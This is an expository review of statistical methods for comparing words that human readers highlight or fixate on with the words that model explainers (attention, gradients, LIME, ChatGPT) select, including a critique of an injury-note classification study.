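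The first row tests whether the explainer and the person agree more than they would by choosing words at random. The last row assumes that both choose only words about the accident and the injury, and tests whether they choose the same ones. A method that only avoided irrelevant words would tend to pass the first test and fail the second. Kappa calculated over every word in a text provides only the first test.

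A stricter correction isn't always better, though. Ignoring "garage" is part of reading the note sensibly, and the score in the last row doesn't reflect it. Choosing the pool after seeing the lists is also risky. The two lists contain seven different words. If those seven were the pool, any two lists of five would share at least three words, the average overlap expected by chance would be 3.57, and corrected agreement would be −0.40. Researchers should therefore define the pool by a rule that doesn't depend on the lists, such as part of speech.

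Evidence words also come in phrases, which the hypergeometric formula doesn't account for. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found that 54.9% of the web page sentences highlighted by many readers were next to another such sentence, compared with 25.3% if the same number had been scattered at random. This clustering can make large overlaps more common without changing the average overlap. Suppose the person and the explainer each choose five consecutive words, and the end of the note wraps round to the beginning so that every starting point is equally likely. The average is still 1.25 shared words, but the chance of sharing three or more rises from 7.3% to 25%. A better null model for highlighted phrases moves whole phrases around the text at random.

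### Testing over many texts

A single note provides little evidence, but most studies have many texts. A permutation test keeps every person's list as it is and redraws each explainer's list from the words of the same text under the chosen null model. It then averages the overlap over all the texts and repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of averages, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. If no random average is that high, p is 1/2,001, or 0.0005. For measures that use a full ranking, such as AUROC, researchers can shuffle the explainer's scores among the words instead.

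Words have to be redrawn within each text, because a word from one text can't replace a word from another, and the overlap expected by chance depends on each text's length.

With enough texts, even very weak agreement will pass this test. Over 40 notes of 20 words, random lists average 1.25 shared words with a standard error of 0.14. An observed average of 1.6 would be about 2.6 standard errors higher, which would rarely happen by chance, yet corrected agreement would be only 0.09. Studies should report the size of the agreement as well as the p-value.

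Researchers use a bootstrap to estimate how much that size might change with other texts. They draw texts from the study with replacement until they have as many as the study had, recalculate the agreement, and repeat. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Texts from the same website or hospital may resemble each other, so it is safer to draw all the texts from a website or hospital together.

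Resampling texts shows what might happen if the same people read new texts. It does not show what might happen with new people. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, faced the same problem when comparing computer models with recordings of brain activity, where both the subjects and the stimuli are samples from something larger. The obvious solution is to resample both at once, but they show that this counts the measurement noise three times and makes the intervals too wide. Their correction combines three bootstraps:

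variance = 2 × (variance over people + variance over stimuli) − variance from resampling both

The argument applies to any experiment whose outcome depends on two such factors, including one where several people highlight the same set of texts.

### Sentences that readers and models choose

The choice of null model can greatly change a result. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that readers highlighted in 120 web documents with those that language models ranked as most important. The task did not involve classification. Nakayashiki and Watanabe both work for Glasp, a highlighting company, and one of them operates the platform that supplied the highlights.

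Each model read a whole document and ranked all its sentences, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe kept the top fifth. Readers had marked as many sentences as they liked, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe excluded those who had marked too few and randomly removed marks from the others until each had the same number of sentences as the models. On the median document, each model and remaining reader had 14 sentences out of 70.

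| Pair | Shared sentences | Expected from position and length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 29.2% | 25.2% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 62.3% | 42.0% | 20.3 points |

If every sentence were equally likely to be selected, the expected overlap would be 20% for both pairs. The two readers' overlap is 9.2 points higher, but over half of that excess disappears once the null model accounts for position and length. Readers tend to mark longer sentences and those near the beginning, so two readers will share some sentences regardless of content. Position and length produce even more overlap between the models' selections. The readers' agreement beyond chance amounts to 0.6 of 14 sentences, and the models' to 2.8.

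The null model replaces each chosen sentence with a random one of similar depth and length from the same document. Depth and length may each differ by up to a tenth of the document's range, which leaves about seven candidates for a typical sentence. With half that tolerance, 27.5% of sentences had no possible replacement but themselves, so the test could not assess them. Doubling the one-tenth tolerance raised the readers' figure from 4.0 to 6.4 points and the models' from 20.3 to 31.7. The models agreed more than the readers at every setting, but the size of the difference depends on the tolerance chosen.

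Nakayashiki and Watanabe needed three attempts to get the null model right. In the first, they calculated the probability that a given sentence would appear in a random selection by adding up the chances that each chosen sentence would be replaced by it. This counts the sentence twice whenever it replaces two chosen sentences. Compared with a simulation, the expected overlap was off by 0.98 sentences for the models and 0.41 for the readers, and the agreement beyond chance was too low.

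The second version replaced each sentence independently, so the random selection shrank whenever two replacements landed on the same sentence. A selection made up of the opening sentences kept only 79% of its size, compared with 93% for readers' selections. The error became apparent because the opening sentences seemed to agree with a random selection well beyond chance, which cannot happen if the correction works. In the final version, the random selections always keep their full size.

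They then repeated this check on purpose. All six pairs that included a random selection came within 0.6 points of zero, and ten pairs of older summarising methods, which rely on features such as word counts, came within 1.1. Under the faulty version, two of those ten pairs had seemed to agree more than two readers do. Running a random list first is a good way to test any null model more elaborate than the hypergeometric one.

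In their other paper, Nakayashiki and Watanabe measured how often such controls fail. They generated selections from position and length alone, so the right answer was always zero. Comparing sentences only with others at a similar depth gave a false positive in 20.5% to 36.5% of simulations, against a nominal rate of 2.5%. Matching on both depth and length reduced this to 4.5% to 7%. They note that earlier studies of human rationales controlled for neither position nor length.

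The models' 20.3 points come from an unusually close pair. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed more than 93% of the pairs that Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested did, and the median pair of models was 9.3 points above chance. The comparison also favored the models, because it used each model's top sentences but a random portion of each reader's marks. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe cut the models' selections in the same random way, the gap between models and readers halved, from 16.3 to 8.2 points. The models also had instructions, while the readers were highlighting for their own purposes. Still, the two models agreed more than the two readers in 79 of the 90 documents that had enough readers, so the direction of the result looks solid.

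### The human ceiling

If two people reading the same text agree only a little beyond chance, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match either of them perfectly. Researchers therefore use the agreement between people as a benchmark. They call it the human ceiling, which is misleading because a model can exceed it.

Richie and colleagues used a simulation to show how a model can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other. Two annotators labeled items yes or no, and both had the same probability of saying yes to a given item. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labeled 100 new items. On average, the model agreed with each annotator at a kappa of 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. This happened because the annotators sometimes gave the less likely answer, at different times, whereas the model always gave the more likely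 one. The model's advantage held in many variants, including some where the annotators had different standards, but disappeared when their decisions depended heavily on information the model didn't have.

The same effect makes a consensus easier to match than a single reader. Suppose each reader of the accident note has a 70% probability of highlighting "wet", independently of the others. Two readers make the same decision about the word 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks "wet" agrees with a single reader 70% of the time and with the majority of five readers 84% of the time, because the majority's decision varies less than a single reader's.

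A study that scores a model against merged highlights but takes its human ceiling from pairs of individuals will therefore make the model look better, relative to people, than it is. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives an example from image labelling, in which four people and an automatic judge labelled 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with the majority label, while pairs of people averaged 0.53. Comparing 0.73 with 0.53 makes the judge look far better than a person, but it agreed with individuals about as well as they agreed with each other.

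A fairer method removes one reader at a time and measures how well that reader and the model each match the consensus of the others. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's paper on position and length, a single reader was 18.2 points more likely to choose a sentence that the other readers favoured than a similar one they didn't. The difference for GPT-5.4 was 18.4 points on the same documents, so it matched the consensus about as well as one reader did.

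Predicting each person from the consensus of the others can also give a better estimate of the real upper limit. Schütt and colleagues use this as the lower bound of what they call the noise ceiling, and their plots mark which models are significantly above chance and which are significantly below the ceiling. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's test, the consensus agreed with the remaining reader by 5.0 points beyond chance, compared with 3.6 for two individual readers on the same documents. With more readers in the consensus, the figure levelled off at about 5.6 points. The best of 18 models reached 4.7 points and the median model 2.1.

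People may disagree because they are inconsistent or because they hold different views, and you can't tell which from a low ceiling. Having the same people repeat the task would help separate the two. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a 1961 experiment in which Rath, Resnick and Savage found that people who selected sentences from a text chose differently when they repeated the task later. If people are consistent but disagree with each other, a consensus may hide two sensible ways of reading the text, and a model that closely follows one of them will still get a mediocre score.

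Ceilings also differ between datasets. Mihaila reports chance-corrected agreement between people of 0.46 for hate speech and 0.84 for film reviews. The film review figure comes from two people checking rationales written by a language model, which probably made agreement easier.

The accident note's top-5 agreement of 0.60 can therefore be close to the highest we could expect or only a little above chance. The table shows where it falls on a scale from chance (0) to the human ceiling (1), using two null models from above and two invented ceilings.

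| | Two people agree at 0.65 | Two people agree at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance is 0.25 (all 20 words) | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Chance is 0.50 (10 content words) | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Such ratios become unreliable when the ceiling is barely above chance, because a small error in either one changes the ratio a lot. The best model in Nakayashiki and Watanabe's panel reached 84% of the ceiling, but the ceiling was only 5.6 points above chance and was based on 15 documents.

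## Eye movements as a record of the words a reader relies on

Unlike highlighting, eye tracking doesn't depend on readers knowing which words mattered to them, and it records what they do while they are still deciding. Using it to find the words readers rely on requires the eye-mind assumption, which the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed in 1980. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, De Langis and Kang (2023) divide this assumption into the claims that the eyes rest on whatever the mind is processing and that they rest there longer when the processing takes more effort.

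To treat gaze words as evidence words, researchers have to add a third claim, that the words a reader spent most effort on decided the label, because neither of the first two claims is about reliance. In the accident note about the wet tiles, "fell" is short, common and easy to read, so a reader may classify the note as a fall after barely looking at that word. The reader would look longer at a misspelt "tyles", even though it would contribute nothing to the label.

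Even the original two claims have exceptions. De Langis and Kang cite a 2004 experiment by Anderson, Bothell and Douglass, who found that eye movements do not reflect memory retrieval. A reader who pauses to remember what the category "struck" includes could be looking at any word. Readers also take in about 21 characters around the point of fixation, so they can read a short word without looking directly at it.

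### What else holds the eye

Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, summarise decades of reading research. Readers look longer at long words and at rare ones, such as unfamiliar names. They often skip short words, and they look at function words less than at content words. They also spend more time on words they did not expect from the preceding text. Researchers measure this as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to a word given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

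The effects of word length and frequency are large. De Langis and Kang recorded 20 people reading short texts that were polite, impolite, positive or negative, and modelled how long they looked at each part. The t statistic, which divides an effect by its uncertainty, was 31.9 for length and −18.2 for frequency, but only 2.4 for whether the text matched the style readers had been told to expect. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) had 24 people read and compare chatbot responses, and found an average correlation of 0.43 between a word's length and its total reading time.

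The words that readers fixate on most can sometimes be predicted from word length alone. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives relative fixation counts for a sentence from a film review, "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry". The four words with the most fixations, "mesmerizing", "achieves", "often" and "poetry", are also the four longest. The rank correlation between fixation count and number of letters is 0.93. "Mesmerizing" is probably the best evidence that the review is positive, but the fixation counts can't show that readers looked at it for that reason.

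People also reread what confuses them, which adds to the total reading time. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about short texts. Reading time correlated negatively with accuracy, from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German. In the chatbot study, readers spent slightly longer on the words of responses that earlier annotators had rejected, even though the preferred responses had longer words on average. In both studies, the longer reading times seem more likely to reflect difficulty or doubt than reliance on the words.

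An explainer can share some of these biases. Adding up the attribution scores of a word's pieces favours long and rare words, so the reader and the explainer may agree on "mesmerizing" because it is long.

### Separating reliance from ordinary reading

Researchers can control for these influences statistically by predicting how long readers look at each word:

reading time = b₀ + b₁ · length + b₂ · frequency + b₃ · surprisal + b₄ · attribution score

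The researchers fit the equation with and without the last term and compare the predictions on words left out of the fitting. If the attribution score improves the predictions, gaze is related to the explainer's scores in a way that length, frequency and surprisal don't account for. That relationship could still have nothing to do with the label. Controlling for these three properties can also remove too much, because words that decide a label are often long, rare or unexpected. If readers relied on "mesmerizing", controlling for its length removes part of the effect they want to find.

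Comparing people who read the same text with and without the task separates the task's effect on gaze from the effects of word length and frequency. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of 269 people who read newspaper paragraphs and answered multiple-choice questions. One group saw the question before the paragraph and the other only afterwards. Annotators had marked the passage needed to answer the question. Readers who knew the question looked significantly longer at words inside that passage than at words outside it, while the other group looked slightly longer at words outside it.

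This is good evidence that gaze depends on what a reader needs from a text. Malmaud and colleagues also trained a model to answer the questions and predict readers' gaze at the same time. It answered more accurately when trained on gaze from people who knew the question than when trained on gaze from people who didn't or on the passages annotators had marked. But the task was question answering, and the analysis of reading times compared whole passages, so we can't tell from this study whether the three or five most-fixated words are the ones a reader relied on.

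The OneStop dataset uses the same design on a larger scale, with eye movements recorded from 360 people reading newspaper articles. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) explains that 60 people read each paragraph with the question in mind and another 60 read it without. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) reports that some articles also appeared twice in a row. Repetition offers another check, since readers who lingered on a word only because it was unexpected should spend less time on it the second time.

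Having a question in mind may change how people read, for example by making them faster. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) controls for this by comparing readers who all have a question, but different ones. It uses OneStop, which has three questions for each paragraph and 20 readers for each question, and tries to infer from a reader's gaze which question they had in mind.

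The same design would work for classification. One group could sort accident notes by cause and another by the part of the body injured. If readers look more at the words they rely on, the first group should look more at "fell" and the second more at "chin".

### Gaze compared with models that classify

Zhao and colleagues compared gaze with a model's attention in sentiment classification, using two existing sets of recordings. In ETSA-II, seven people read 392 sentences and labelled each one positive or negative. In ZuCo, 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews but had to rate the film for only 47 of them. The ZuCo readers knew they might be asked for a rating, but most of the recordings were of ordinary reading.

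Attention, a part of many neural networks, gives each word a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network that averages the words of a sentence using these weights and then chooses a label. They left out the layers that would have let it use context, so a word gets the same raw score in every sentence, as in a dictionary of sentiment words. The network's F1 for the labels was 66% on ZuCo, which has three categories, and 79% on ETSA-II, which has two.

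Zhao and colleagues compared the four words with the highest attention weights to the top four gaze words and found that about 50% matched on ZuCo and about 40% on ETSA-II. They plotted a random baseline but did not state its value. This baseline is 4/n for a sentence of n words, so two random lists would share 57% of their words on average in the seven-word sentence about "mesmerizing poetry".

Their results for random weights also give an estimate of the baseline for the whole datasets. They averaged the absolute values of the sentences' rank correlations, so even random weights had an average correlation with the model's weights of 0.22 on ZuCo and 0.20 on ETSA-II. For unrelated rankings of n words, this average should be about 0.8/√(n − 1), which implies that a typical sentence has 14 words in ZuCo and 17 in ETSA-II.

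| Top-four overlap | ZuCo | ETSA-II |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | about 50% | about 40% |
| Random words (14 and 17 per sentence) | 29% | 24% |
| Random content words, if there are 8 and 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Chance-corrected agreement, all words | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Gaze and attention clearly agree more than random lists do. The third row assumes that both lists contain only content words. That won't be true of every sentence, but the row shows how much of the overlap could come from avoiding words like "the" and "of". Readers skip those words because they are short and predictable, whereas the model gives them low weights because they occur in both positive and negative reviews.

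The kinds of words on the lists provide slightly better evidence that readers and the model both focus on sentiment. On ZuCo, adjectives were among the four words readers fixated on most often 1.9 times as often as their share of the sentence would predict. The figure was between 1.2 and 1.5 for nouns, verbs and adverbs, so skipping function words doesn't fully explain the preference for adjectives. The model's figure for adjectives was 1.7. On ETSA-II, the model's figure for adjectives was much higher than the readers', at 2.5 against 1.6. However, Zhao and colleagues did not control for word length.

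Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, tested whether training a model on the readers' task makes its attributions match their gaze more closely. They used the ZuCo film reviews and a second set of ZuCo sentences, which readers searched for relations between the things mentioned. The models classified the reviews into three sentiment categories and the other sentences into nine relation categories. Wu and colleagues scored each word by the size of its gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's score for the correct label is to that word. They then calculated the rank correlation between these attribution scores and each word's share of reading time, averaged over readers.

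| Model and task | Trained for the task | General training only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, sentiment | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| BERT base, relations | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 base, sentiment | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 base, relations | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Training for the task raised the correlation for most models, and Wu and colleagues conclude that matching the model's task to the reader's is important. But the increases are quite small. BERT already correlated with gaze at 0.55 before it learned to classify reviews, so most of its agreement with readers has little to do with how it chooses a label. Even with random weights, the correlation was 0.24. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues summed the gradients of a word's pieces, which favours long words, and did not control for length.

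They also found that BERT's correlation with gaze on the film reviews was higher for the readers' combined gaze (0.61) than for a single reader's (0.41 on average). Models did not agree more with the readers who did the task more accurately. Better classifiers did not agree more with readers either, since BERT large and RoBERTa were more accurate than BERT base but had lower correlations.

### Agreement after accounting for surface properties

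Mouratidi and Poesio included surface controls when they compared two models with ZuCo recordings of 12 people. In normal reading, people read 300 sentences and answered a comprehension question after each. In task-specific reading, they read 407 sentences and decided whether each one contained a particular relation, which is a yes/no classification. The models received similar instructions before each sentence, and the researchers extracted scores for the words, but the models did not classify anything.

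One of the models, BERT, is an encoder, which interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. The other, Llama 3.1-8B, is a decoder, like most current chatbots, and processes text from left to right, so it can use only earlier words. Mouratidi and Poesio calculated three kinds of score: the attention weights, attention flow (which follows the weights through all the layers) and the gradient.

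BERT's best results came from attention flow, which correlated with gaze at 0.74 in normal reading and 0.62 in task-specific reading. Its gradient scores correlated at 0.68 and 0.53. Llama's best attention layer reached about 0.40 in normal reading and a similar level in task-specific reading. Its gradient scores reached only 0.27 and 0.18, and its attention flow scores showed almost no correlation, at −0.11 and 0.05.

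Mouratidi and Poesio then predicted reading times from word length, frequency, surprisal and whether the word was a function word, with and without the models' scores. All three of BERT's scores improved the predictions. With attention flow included, the predictors together explained about half of the variance in held-out data. Llama's attention weights and gradients also improved the predictions, but the predictors explained less of the variance, 30% to 40% with the attention weights. The agreement between gaze and these models therefore goes beyond what word length and the other controls explain.

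It is doubtful that this agreement reflects the words readers use as evidence. BERT's agreement was lower with people looking for something specific than with people simply reading, even though the search required a decision about every sentence. Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that the models can't reproduce the selective attention of a reader with a goal. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that general training produces most of the correlation. However, the two kinds of reading used different sentences, which may account for some of the difference.

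The gap between BERT and Llama is also hard to interpret because Llama has about 70 times as many parameters and was trained to predict the next word rather than to fill in missing ones. Its attention was more closely related to surprisal than to word length or frequency, which may reflect that training. Researchers would need to compare models of similar size to find out whether encoders agree more with readers.

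### Gaze compared with highlighted words

If gaze words and highlighted words both showed what a reader relied on, they should overlap a lot. De Langis and Kang tested this with 90 short texts in an experiment meant to isolate the effect of style. Readers learned, for example, that they would see polite messages, but two of the ten messages in each block were impolite. Other readers saw the same messages when they expected them, so the difference in gaze should show which words revealed the unexpected style. The readers paid attention to style but did not classify the texts, because De Langis and Kang wanted reading to be fairly natural and because readers looking for politeness would also have noticed signs of impolite style.

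They joined each function word to the nearest content word and counted a unit as important if its score was above the median. The gaze measures had a Jaccard overlap of between 0.26 and 0.31 with words highlighted by three other people, and the same overlap with words selected by an explainer applied to BERT. Two random lists that each contain half of the units have an overlap of about 1/3, so these results are no better than chance. However, ties at the median could have made the lists shorter, and if each list contained 40% of the units, the chance overlap would be 0.25. Reading time also had a correlation of only −0.01 with both the highlights and the explainer's scores, while the highlights and the explainer's scores had a correlation of 0.17 with each other.

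One of the polite texts, "Thank you for your kind comment", suggests why. People highlighted "thank you", but readers spent more time looking at "your kind comment". "Thank you" makes the sentence polite, but it is so familiar that it takes little effort to read. Readers also looked longer at names, usernames and film titles. They can therefore spend little time on the words that decide a label and more on words that are just slower to read.

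Brandl and colleagues found more agreement in question answering, where the relevant words are easier to define. They used webcam recordings of 126 people reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. The readers saw the question before and during reading. Other people had marked the answer in the text, usually two or three words out of 80 to 100. Reading times predicted which words were marked with an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to four language models, reached 0.67 to 0.96.

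An explainer can thus match human annotations better than human gaze does. This is understandable because the models had been trained to output the marked answer, while readers had to find it and read other words along the way. Webcams are also imprecise. Even with the same laptop and lighting, gaze recordings averaged 54% accuracy for people without glasses and 20% for people with them. Among 19 unpaid volunteers with better recordings, the median AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.81.

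Brandl and colleagues also ranked five ways of scoring words, once using gaze and once using the marked answers. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and language, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. Gaze that is too noisy to identify the evidence in one text may still be useful for comparing explainers over many texts.

### Comparisons with newer models

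Most of this research uses older models. BERT dates from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019, and OPT, the newest model that Wu and colleagues tested, from 2022. The results may not hold for the models people use today.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested a wider range of models, including several versions of Llama and Mistral and three reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Their readers chose the better of two chatbot responses, so they were judging quality rather than classifying text by topic or sentiment. Llama 3 and 3.1 agreed less with gaze than Llama 2 did, and the basic version of Llama 3.1 generally agreed more than the versions trained to follow instructions or predict preferences. The reward models agreed more with readers when they received the question along with the response, as the readers had. For each model, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported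 the layer that correlated best with gaze, which makes agreement look somewhat higher than it would for a layer chosen in advance.

*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compares language models with models that also process images. Using 7,421 word pairs, it compares the models' attention between two words with readers' backward eye movements between the same words. These eye movements show which earlier words readers return to from a given word, information that a list of the most-fixated words doesn't include. But the participants were reading naturally, one sentence at a time, so their eye movements are not evidence of how people classify text.

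Nearly all of these comparisons need a model's attention weights or gradients, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models. Occlusion and cited words don't need them. The injury-coding experiment compared gaze with the words ChatGPT cited, and also checked the gaze data against what readers said while thinking aloud.

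## An injury-coding experiment with eye tracking, LIME and ChatGPT

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in June 2024, Venkatesh and colleagues collected gaze words, an explainer's words and ChatGPT's cited words for the same 204 accident notes. They conclude that the top three words of a trained classifier and of ChatGPT agreed with people's more than later predictive words did. They suggest that people and models used the same one to three words, typically the injury or the object involved, even when they chose different categories. They also conclude that the classifier's reasoning was closer to people's than to ChatGPT's, because its overlap with people fell less steeply from its first word to its fifth.

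The agreement on the top words is probably real, but the difference between people and ChatGPT may come largely from the length of the lists.

### Texts, readers and models

The notes came from the Queensland Injury Surveillance Unit, which collects emergency department records in the Australian state. They dated from 2018, and professional coders had already coded each one by cause of injury. Venkatesh and colleagues used 34 notes for each of six codes: CUT, FALL, STRUCK, BURN, MOTORVEHICLE and OTHER. Random guessing would therefore be right 17% of the time.

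The 51 participants were between 23 and 30 years old and had no significant knowledge of injury data. English was not the first language of 36 of them. After reading a definition of each code, every participant classified 12 notes, two per code, without knowing that the codes were equally common. Three people read each note, giving 612 readings. Venkatesh and colleagues divide these into three batches, each covering all 204 notes once. Each reading produced two lists of the top ten gaze words, one ranked by fixation count and the other by duration.

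The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for every word in a note and converts the totals into a probability for each code. It was trained on 120,000 notes that the unit's coders processed between 2013 and 2017. LIME, run through the ELI5 software package, supplied the classifier's top five words. Since a logistic regression is close to linear, LIME's linear approximation is probably more faithful here than it would be for a neural network.

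ChatGPT-3.5 received no training examples. The first prompt asked it to choose "the most appropriate type of injury" from the six codes, and the second asked for the three most indicative words. As quoted, the prompts name the codes but omit the definitions that participants saw. They also ask about the type of injury, although the codes describe its cause. In the invented note about the wet tiles, the cause is a fall but the injury is a cut, so a model could answer the question sensibly and still be marked wrong.

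### Accuracy

The regression agreed with the official code on 172 of the 204 notes (84.3%) and ChatGPT-3.5 on 156 (76.5%). Three other classifiers agreed on between 78.9% and 85.8%. Venkatesh and colleagues tried two more language models, Llama 2, which got 164 right (80.4%), and GPT-4, which got 140 (68.6%). They conclude that a simple classifier trained on many similar texts can match or outperform untrained language models and non-experts. Llama 2 was only eight notes behind the regression, so "match" seems safer than "outperform" in its case.

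| Code | Regression | ChatGPT-3.5 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BURN | 74% | 97% | about 91% in each batch |
| CUT | 82% | 79% | 59%, 76% and 68% |
| STRUCK | 79% | 62% | 53% and 32% in the second and third batches |
| OTHER | 79% | 53% | 38%, 71% and 59% |

The regression did best on MOTORVEHICLE, at 97%. Its biggest advantage over ChatGPT was on OTHER, where the code's name gives almost no information and examples should help most. It did worst on BURN, where people and ChatGPT did well.

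The participants' published figures are hard to reconcile. Participants in the second batch correctly classified about 76% of the notes in the five codes other than MOTORVEHICLE. But when their results are split by the difficulty of the notes, their highest accuracy at any level is 68%, so their overall accuracy can't be above that. Both figures could be right only if they misclassified more than two thirds of the motor vehicle accidents, yet Venkatesh and colleagues describe MOTORVEHICLE as one of the two codes people handled best. By either set of figures, no batch was as accurate overall as the regression, but it is unclear whether the second batch was more accurate than ChatGPT.

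Some of the "errors" may also be disagreements with imperfect labels. Catchpoole, Nanda and colleagues (2022), in *Application of a Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Tool*, asked two experts to recode 1,668 records from a children's hospital that the same unit had processed. The unit's coders had chosen the same cause as the experts in 90.9% of cases. These coders also see information that the triage nurse entered after meeting the patient, whereas the participants had only the note. The regression had an advantage over the participants too, because it learned from the coders' earlier decisions and could pick up conventions that a participant would have to guess, such as always filing an injury from a dropped knife under CUT.

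### Checking gaze against spoken explanations

Venkatesh and colleagues asked participants to explain each choice aloud, and compared the words they mentioned with the words they had looked at most. Alignment was high (three or more shared words) in 52% of cases, medium (two) in 19% and low (one or none) in 29%. Venkatesh and colleagues take the 71% of cases with high or medium alignment as evidence that eye tracking captured human reasoning well.

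The alignment depends heavily on how much participants said. A participant who explained "because he fell" would have mentioned only one word from the note, so the alignment would be low even if "fell" was the top gaze word. A participant who retold the whole accident would mention three words from almost any list of ten.

A random ten-word list drawn from a note with 20 distinct words contains half of them. The table shows how often such a list would reach each level of alignment.

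| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Random list, four words mentioned | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Random list, five words mentioned | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Random list, six words mentioned in 76% of cases and one word in the rest | 52% | 19% | 29% |

The last row was chosen to reproduce the reported figures, so it shows only that the three percentages can't distinguish informative gaze from random lists, not that participants spoke this way. Distinguishing them would require knowing how many words each participant mentioned, or how well their explanations matched another person's gaze words for the same note.

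Gaze is also especially doubtful evidence of which words participants relied on in this experiment, because the notes were full of misspellings and medical terms, and many participants were reading them in a second language.

### Overlap between the regression and the readers

For each of the regression's top five words, Venkatesh and colleagues report six one-way counts of the notes in which a reader's top ten included it, one for each combination of batch and gaze measure. The first word matched most often and the second somewhat less, followed by a larger drop. The fourth word matched in 80 to 105 notes and the fifth in 80 to 110. (They sometimes give the total as 206 notes instead of 204, which makes little difference.)

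Matching in half the notes sounds like substantial agreement, but a random list of ten words would often do the same.

| Distinct words in each note | Notes in which a random ten-word list contains a given word | Notes in which a random three-word list contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 146 (71%) | 44 (21%) |
| 20 | 102 (50%) | 31 (15%) |
| 25 | 82 (40%) | 24 (12%) |
| 30 | 68 (33%) | 20 (10%) |

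The counts for the fourth and fifth words are about what chance would produce if the notes had between 19 and 26 distinct words. Chance alone would move each count by about seven notes either way.

Venkatesh and colleagues don't report how long their notes were, but earlier papers using the same source give some idea. *Injury narrative text classification using factorization model* (Chen, Vallmuur and Nayak, 2015) used 15,000 of the unit's records from 2009 to 2012. It gives an average length of 70 and a maximum of 254, without saying whether these are words or characters. They must be characters, because *Identifying work related injuries* (McKenzie, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) reports that the injury description field held at most 255 characters. The average description was therefore only 12 to 14 words long.

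If the 204 notes were that short, a random list would contain the regression's fourth word in at least about 146 of them, and the reported agreement would be far below chance. The notes in the experiment were probably longer than average. Ten-word lists require notes of more than ten words, and Venkatesh and colleagues rated 130 of the 204 as medium or high in complexity. Triage notes also vary a lot in length between hospitals. *The Use and Structure of Emergency Nurses’ Triage Narrative Data*, a review of 96 studies, lists an average of 14.6 words in one study and 35 in another. At 35 distinct words per note, chance would account for 58 matches, and the agreement on the fourth and fifth words would be modestly above chance.

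The average note length wouldn't quite be enough to work out the chance level, because short notes raise it more than long ones lower it. If half the notes had 15 distinct words and half had 25, random lists would match in 109 notes on average, compared with 102 if they all had 20. The right baseline is the sum of 10/n over all the notes, which anyone with the original texts could calculate in minutes.

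The conclusion about the top words is better supported. A random list is equally likely to contain the regression's first word and its fifth, so chance can't explain why the first matched more often. But some of the difference may be unrelated to the readers' decisions. The regression's first word is likely to be something like "laceration" or "motorbike", whereas its fifth may be "on" or "his", which readers tend to skip in any text.

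The study could have measured how much readers agree with each other. Three people read every note because Venkatesh and colleagues wanted to account for human variability, but they don't report how many gaze words the three shared. That number would have provided a human ceiling and a much better baseline than random words, since it reflects readers' shared tendency to skip short words and stare at misspellings. If two readers' top-ten lists shared six words, and a reader's and the regression's shared three, the regression would look much less human than it does from the published counts.

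### ChatGPT's shorter lists

Venkatesh and colleagues found that the regression's overlap with ChatGPT fell more steeply from its first word to its fifth than its overlap with the readers did. They interpreted this as "better alignment in the reasoning of classification choices between ML and humans", where "ML" refers to the regression.

The comparison would be fair if ChatGPT's lists were as long as the readers'. Venkatesh and colleagues write that they asked ChatGPT for its top ten words, ranked by importance. But in the prompt they quote, they asked for three words and didn't mention an order, so a list could grow longer only when they split ChatGPT's phrases into single words. For example, "fell off ladder", "landed on wrist" and "swollen" would make seven words. Unless ChatGPT's answers were unusually wordy, many of its lists must have had well under ten words.

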